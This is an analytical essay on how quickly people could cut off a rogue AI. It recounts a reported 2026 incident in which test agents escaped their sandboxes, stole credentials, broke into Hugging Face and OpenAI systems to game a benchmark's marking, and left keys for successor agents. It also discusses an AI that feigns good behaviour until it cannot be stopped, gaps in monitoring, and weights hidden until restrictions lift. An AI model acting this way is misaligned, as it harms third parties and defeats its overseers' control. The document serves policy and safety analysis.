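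Anything that involves the physical world should also improve more slowly than software. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues this with a model in which an agent has to discover which actions work. If the remaining problems are easy, even random attempts succeed quickly, and greater intelligence makes the agent only 1.8 times as fast. If they are hard, intelligence helps more, but the agent has to run experiments that take time. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff from new physical inventions therefore has to explain how the tests could be finished so quickly. The argument applies well to chip plants and robots, but much less to finding a new way into a server, which an AI can test in seconds.

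Few people seem to rely on physical limits when they argue that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of 143 arguments about the risk, found two speakers who did so and ten who argued that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future.

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments would have less time to adapt and should learn to respond faster. They are particularly worried about threats that AI speeds up more than it speeds up the remedies. For example, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. A cut-off has the same disadvantage, because copies of an AI can spread by themselves, while people have to find and disconnect the machines. The paper therefore recommends making emergency plans in advance, including for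 a loss of control. Governments can also rehearse their response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such exercises about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Chan and colleagues themselves give the best reply. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. It could also speed up work on safety. An emergency plan would still be useful in a slow takeoff, and it costs little compared with the systems it is meant to protect.

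### An AI that waits

The cases so far involve an AI that does something people could notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough not to start a fight it could still lose. They expect it to behave well, or appear to, until people could no longer stop it.

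A patient AI could openly practise running power stations and chip plants, because companies would pay it to do the work. This would largely defeat the argument by AI Impacts that people would notice an AI practising. The AI could gain customers, income and grateful supporters in the same way, without breaking any rules.

W starts with the AI's first act outside human control, so if the AI delays that act until a cut-off would fail, W is zero. Nothing alerts humans before then, so D, A, C and E don't begin until it is too late. The cut-off would fail even if everyone agreed to it instantly, so coordination delay would not be the cause.

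But waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developer will probably replace it. The Claude Opus models in Palisade's test came out three to six months apart. At that pace, an AI that planned to wait five years would have 10 to 20 successors. Unless they shared its goals, they would have no reason to carry out its plan. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* points out that an early rogue AI would therefore have to work out in secret how to give another AI particular goals, which is known as the alignment problem. Human researchers haven't managed this reliably. If the AI couldn't either, it might decide to escape before it was replaced.

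An AI that escaped for this reason would be much less dangerous than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It would still depend on people for chips and electricity, and its first unauthorized act might alert somebody. People could then still cut it off, though it could immediately start making that harder by dispersing. This reply is weaker if successive models share the same goals, for example because the developer trains each one partly on the output of the last.

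A patient AI might not misbehave until it is too late to cut it off, so people could also watch how much it controls. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Governments could similarly limit the share of a power grid that one model may run, or require operators to show once a year that they can manage without it. They would have to agree on those limits while the AI was useful, popular and apparently harmless.

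## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about both speeds?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts public AI models. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorization. Both companies have published dated accounts, so both the agents and the people responding to them can be timed.

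The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

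### Two clocks for one attack

The times below are in UTC. Most come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| July 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | Overloaded the server they used for messages | OpenAI took the server offline and replaced it |
| 7 | Began new test runs | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 | Reached the internet at 00:06 and were messaging again by 16:01 | – |
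| 11 | Took the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran commands there from 16:07 | – |
| 12 | Gained administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked servers) | – |
| 13 | Last recorded action at Hugging Face at 14:14 | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 16 | – | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 | – | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
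| 19 | Took over a research cluster inside OpenAI | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 | – | The two companies connected their investigations |
| 23 | – | OpenAI's staff had reported the model family shut down |
| 29 | – | OpenAI shut down one more version of the model |

The agents had been leaving each other messages since May on an internal server that supplied software packages. The server was later rebuilt empty, and OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about. But once the tests resumed, the repair kept the agents off the internet for a day at most. In the runs that outside investigators later examined, the first agents started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Some agents were online about three hours later and messaging by a new route within 19 hours.

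The agents moved even faster at Hugging Face. They shared the first stolen credentials with other agents within 26 minutes of stealing them, and they had administrator-level access to several clusters less than 13 hours after running their first command there.

Hugging Face needed about two days to remove the intruders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the intrusion. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the alert for this attack may not have reached anyone that quickly. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then used an open-weight model on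 the company's own machines, which finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Even so, Hugging Face knew only that an AI had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. (The timeline by Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawn from a conference talk by OpenAI, lists this contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's later written account is probably the safer source.)

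The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own servers, and at first nobody there linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, a longer conversation that day might have saved three days.

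### Which stage took the time

Only OpenAI could shut the model down, so its response is the one to compare with a cut-off.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (D) | Internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Attribution (A) | Alert to the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |
| Coordination (C) | 20 July | None recorded |
| Execution (E) | 20 July to 23 July, or to 29 July for the last version | 3 or 9 days |

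D and A took about 12 of the 15 days to 23 July, or 12 of the 21 days to 29 July. Detection took 11.5 days, close to the 11-day median that Mandiant found for ordinary break-ins, even though OpenAI had the advantage of owning the machines the agents ran on.

OpenAI also had some luck. Something other than the attack on Hugging Face set off the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part only when Hugging Face traced the attack back.

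The stages overlapped at the end, as OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, before anyone knew about the link to Hugging Face. In those hours the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of a machine in the research cluster. By early the next morning, staff were deleting 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

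At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents were locked out before the attack was attributed. Staff detected them and locked them out within 2.4 days of the first data theft, and it took about another week to identify who was behind the attack. As with SolarWinds, the victim could protect its own servers without that information.

There was one small joint action during the attack. The agents had been using a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, as a base. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to get the agents locked out of the application. Such a request is much easier to grant than a request to shut down a data centre.

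OpenAI needed nobody's permission to shut down its models, but execution was still slower than one might expect. Two days after staff reported that the model family was shut down, the company stopped all remaining training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Four days later, it shut down a little-used checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that the earlier sweep had missed. Responders working on somebody else's machines could easily miss a version too.

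### Warnings before the attack

The detection time of 11.5 days depends on counting from 8 July to the alert on 19 July. But someone at OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour much earlier.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym. They also found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the package server with administrator rights. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later.

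Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the responders of 27 June knew that something was wrong and that AI agents were doing it. By the definitions used for the cut-off window, they had finished both detection and attribution for that episode. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later misjudgement, in which the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, although another team had seen them in May.

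One company failed to share information internally, so this doesn't count as coordination delay between companies. It may still be a bad sign for joint action, because two teams with the same employer didn't combine their observations in six weeks, and a cloud provider and a foreign ministry would probably find it harder.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

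The agents gave no warning themselves. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and the agent didn't tell a human in any of them.

### How the agents coordinated

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

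The agents reached agreement quickly, but not always well. Some announced a plan and went ahead unless another agent vetoed it. None of the four fast human cases used this kind of default. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and received none. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face until a second agent gave it the go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Vetoes sometimes worked. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first dropped the idea. But agents also ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

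It helped that nearly all the agents had the same goal. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), inferred from the agents' behaviour that they were trying to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, agree but think the agents were trying more to learn how the test was marked than to steal answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, about 60% were mainly investigating the marking, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

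The agents already had a way to work out the answers and could have had full marks without attacking anybody. But they wrongly believed that the marking system would also check whether they had used the intended method.

### How far to trust these findings

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that these cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

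Wijk and colleagues could not question the main research model or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, although they write that, apart from what they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and they say this affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions.

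More importantly for comparing the two speeds, they did not examine how OpenAI responded. The timing of the agents' actions therefore has some independent support, but the timing of OpenAI's response rests on the company's own account. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to have responded quickly, though it did make the unflattering disclosure that its staff investigated the alert of 27 June and saw no need to stop the test.

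### What the agents did not do

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that any model weights left OpenAI's systems or that an agent tried to survive a shutdown. The agents could break into other companies' computers, but the models ran on OpenAI's own, so OpenAI alone could stop them. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent took the error to mean that the server was busy and decided to wait. Others had deliberately risked ending their own runs to gather information for the other agents.

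Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to 13 July, so the evidence about the later shutdown comes from OpenAI alone. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped simultaneously, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents continued working for another day and a half.

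The agent that had set up the main board had already written up its findings for a successor with a larger computing budget. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. People who shut down a rogue AI may therefore also have to find anything it left behind that a later AI could use.

### Twelve weeks to tell a government

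The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it described another incident, in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The slowest known response involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

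Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 days, depending on the exact date in August. That is longer than the whole window in either invented case (10 and 30 days). OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. Some of that time may have been spent checking what had happened, which would count as attribution. But if a cut-off had needed Australia's help, its officials could not have agreed to anything before they heard about the incident, so any time between attribution and the notice would count towards C.

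OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it found the connection. The difference is hard to explain from the dates alone, but one possible reason is that Hugging Face was already investigating and could confirm the evidence in a phone call or two, whereas nobody in the Australian government was expecting to hear from OpenAI.

### Were people too slow?

During the worst stretches of the July incident, the agents moved in hours while organizations took days. The agents went from their first command at Hugging Face to administrator-level access within hours, and on 19 July they took over part of OpenAI's research systems after the alert but before the response.

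But it picks out the agents' fastest moments. They first stole data from Hugging Face more than three days after they reached the internet. They also had tens of thousands of parallel runs and a great deal of computing power, all paid for by OpenAI. A rogue AI on a few hijacked servers would have far fewer resources, so it would probably need longer to carry out an attack of this size.

The other reading is that the victim stopped the attack by itself, and that people lost most of the time detecting the attack and identifying its source. The dates support this reading better, but Hugging Face was facing a weakened attacker by 13 July because so many agents had stopped the day before. Hugging Face also protected only itself. After it locked the agents out, agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems until 19 July, and Hugging Face could not have stopped them even if it had known.

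Coordination delay (C) was clearly not decisive here. When OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were responsible, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, so even instant agreement would not have prevented it. But C was close to zero only because OpenAI owned all the machines its models ran on. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four outside services, whose owners OpenAI still had to notify nine days later, on 29 July. If those services had been running copies of the model, OpenAI would have needed their owners to switch the copies off.

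## How ready are governments and companies to act together against a rogue AI?

Nobody has yet had to organise a cut-off across several companies and countries, so there is no real case to show how long it would take. The closest example is a role-play that the RAND Corporation ran in 2025 with American officials and analysts.

### Four rehearsals on paper

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours, required no preparation and had room for 10 to 16 people. The players played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

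In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, about a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories.

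The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore lengthen the coordination delay (C) even after investigators had corrected the mistake, because the United States and China would have to de-escalate before they could cooperate.

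The players listed measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Governments could start on these while investigators were still working out who was responsible.

The players also found that they had no plan. In all four runs they wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could shut them down. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers whole industries and is little use to an engineer who has to find specific systems to shut down. They would also have needed help at short notice from the companies, some of them foreign, that build and run the machines. In one run, players pointed out that the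 AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate the shutdown.

They couldn't agree on what to ask of the public either. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others worried that people would smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise does not measure how long a real response would take. The week between its two halves was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. Nobody played China or a cloud company, so the exercise could not show whether they would refuse, demand better evidence or fail to respond. The players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in the script the AI had already spread everywhere. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts.

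A role-play is better at revealing which facts people ask for and which of their options clash than at measuring C. Four different groups asked for much the same things. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players receive some of the missing tools and plans, to find out which help. To measure C, somebody would have to send an unannounced mock alert to real duty officers at several ministries and cloud companies and time how long they took to agree.

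### Noticing the AI and finding out whose it is

Detecting a rogue AI depends mostly on developers watching their own models. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that outsiders did little to check developers' tests and monitoring. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Open-weight models are even harder to watch, since anyone can modify one and run it with little oversight.

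After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring. The earlier system did not cover every workload in which models used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In the new system, automated classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to other automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning.

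OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The alert of 27 June was correct, but the staff who investigated it let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would first have had to show that the alert was false. The rule isn't automatic, though, because someone still has to stop the run, possibly in the middle of the night.

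The company set these targets for itself, and the time counts only from when its monitoring notices something. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, including some by Anthropic, which found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The rule also covers only OpenAI's own training and testing, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a copy running on someone else's server wouldn't trigger an alert.

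OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the July breach. If so, it would have detected the agents less than three days after they first accessed the internet, instead of 11.5 days after.

Outsiders have found things that OpenAI missed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that the company's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and apparently used them to probe the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He found the evidence more than three months later. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's events, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what its report described. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them publicly.

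Governments and companies are also poorly prepared to trace a rogue AI to its owner. The players in the RAND exercises wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI and find out who owned it. They weren't sure whether the government should build one or borrow experts from AI companies, where most of them work. Either way, the team would need logs from whoever owned the affected networks.

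Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks, hidden patterns in the text a model produces, could help identify a rogue AI. This might work for a copy that still runs the developer's software, but an AI that controls its own copy could presumably switch the watermark off.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

Once responders know which AI they are dealing with, somebody has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to alert a minister. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The AI companies' safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate a risk. Without a threshold, officials would have to argue during the incident about whether it counts as an emergency, which adds to C even if all of them are willing to act.

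In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors apply the criteria in order, then escalate the incident, send an alert so that countries share information, or discard the incident as needing no international response.

Three kinds of incident go straight to escalation, even if no one has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, exfiltration of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The idea comes from the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Most other incidents qualify for escalation only if they cause severe harm and need containment across borders, but assessors can count several small incidents with the same cause as one.

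Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The only case they classed as loss of control, which involved a misaligned autonomous agent, qualified for an alert. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI was clearly part of the cause. A rogue AI that spread quietly might not fit that description until late.

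A checklist like this could prevent much of the argument, but only if somebody reports the incident. Gomez and colleagues find a gap in existing law, which mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it has caused harm such as death or injury. The law's only trigger that requires no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The EU's AI Act also defines serious incidents by harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

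An AI that copied itself to a rented server and stayed hidden for a month might therefore cause nothing that had to be reported in the period when it would be easiest to cut off. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before any harm when three things are true: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. All three could easily be true of an escaped model.

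Even when an incident is reportable, the deadlines are long compared with the invented windows.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach (including exfiltrated weights), 10 to 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved |
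| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |

In the ten-day case, somebody noticed the AI on the sixth day. If a company discovered a reportable incident that day and took all 15 days that California normally allows, it would report the incident on day 21, 11 days after the window had closed. Under the European code, the reporting period starts only when attribution is nearly complete.

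China has a much shorter deadline for cyber incidents in general. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious ones within an hour. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, also covers AI risks, but it is a general plan for all kinds of emergencies, including earthquakes and epidemics.

### How far to go, and who may order it

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure people would have to restrict.

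- Class 0 goes no further than a single data centre, and the developer can usually handle the incident without outside help.
- Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots. Against a rogue AI, it also includes a coordinated international response.
- Class 2 means shutting down power and production on a large scale. It could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so it needs very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

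Responders facing a hostile AI would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the AI was contained. Coordination becomes important when an emergency moves from Class 0 to Class 1, because a developer or data-centre owner can no longer deal with it alone. Gruetzemacher expects this to be a big jump, because an AI that needs more than one data centre shut down has probably spread well beyond two or three. If so, governments would have no medium-sized emergency to practise on.

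This is one researcher's proposal, and it leaves out detection, verification and the politics between countries. Those omissions matter because governments would spend much of C checking each other's evidence and bargaining. The paper suggests that a rule may be needed for going to Class 2 by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Such a rule would remove the wait, but it would be extremely dangerous, because staff in a power station's control room could mistake an ordinary telephone network failure for an emergency of this kind.

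### A telephone line between Washington and Beijing

The players in all four RAND runs wanted a back channel to China that officials had set up beforehand. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a similar channel. The White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. Each government described the channel in one sentence, without specifying a response time or naming an official to answer calls.

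The channel between the US and China was still being set up in November, so it is very unlikely to have been rehearsed by then. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was covering a public speech.) On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were due to be settled within days.

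The two governments had also promised to hold their next exchange on AI in November, and Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen on the 19th. Afterwards, Bessent singled out an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

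For the planned US-China AI incident channel to work, both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). He said they would then need a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel.

The American half of that arrangement was weak in July. A government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of, and two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had told the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

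The threshold for making a call could change its timing by days. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If they waited for such harm, the call might not come until the hospital had closed, even though the agent had broken in earlier.

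Even a basic phone line between Washington and Beijing could help with attribution. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. In the RAND exercises, that assurance could have decided whether the players moved forces or asked for help. Either government might lie, but its claim would be easier to believe if it came with logs that the other side's technicians could check and was made by people they had spoken to before.

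The line would help less with a joint cut-off. Officials would already know whom to call and might avoid some hours of suspicion, but the announcements don't commit either country to switching anything off. The line also connects only two governments. If copies of an AI were running in Ireland, Brazil and Singapore, as in the earlier example, Washington and Beijing would still have to call three other governments even if they agreed within an hour.

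Competition between the United States and China will probably limit what they build together. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could currently support. A shared list of who runs which chips would be among the most helpful tools for a cut-off, but it is also the information each country would most like to have about the other.

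### Finding the right machines

Switching off a data centre is fairly easy once people know which one. Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the technical measures are that governments would need to halt dangerous AI. "High" means there is no technological obstacle to a measure, though it may not be in use. "Low" means that not even a working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
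| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Moving AI chips into a small number of registered sites | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location securely | Low |
| Monitoring what chips do through features built into the hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low |

These preliminary estimates come from a short 2025 workshop paper, but the pattern is plausible. Governments could already count the chips in large data centres if they chose to, but it is much harder to find out remotely what a given chip is doing.

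Responders need to know both where a large AI could be running and where it is actually running. A register of chips helps with the first by ruling out most buildings in the world. For the second, somebody has to look at the network traffic or the computers' workloads. Barnett and colleagues mention tracing an AI by its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The address leads to a network, whose operator can look up the customer. But the customer may be an accountant whose hijacked office computer is relaying messages from somewhere else. Each step may involve another company, and sometimes another country's courts.

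Some invented figures suggest how much a register could save. Suppose k copies are hidden among N data centres, and investigators check the sites in random order. On average, they find the last copy after checking

k(N + 1) / (k + 1)

sites. With four copies and 200 possible sites, that is about 161 sites, or eight days at 20 a day. If records of chips and power use narrow the list to 20 sites, investigators need less than a day. In the 30-day case, a search of eight days instead of the two allowed for execution would cut the time for talks from 20 days to 14. In the ten-day case, it would take up most of the window by itself, and even instant agreement would come too late. The formula assumes that the copies stay where they are, which is generous to the investigators.

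Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because it will get harder as more chips go into use. They warn that otherwise a halt may be difficult even if governments want one. Some of the RAND players likewise suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other machines connected to the internet, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. In two of the runs, players worried that the ability to switch off so many products centrally could threaten security and civil rights.

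Responders would also have to decide when to turn everything back on. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among home computers and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds signs that governments are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the weights and restarts the AI. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends that systems restart in a diagnostic safe mode and stay in it until someone has verified that the threat is gone.
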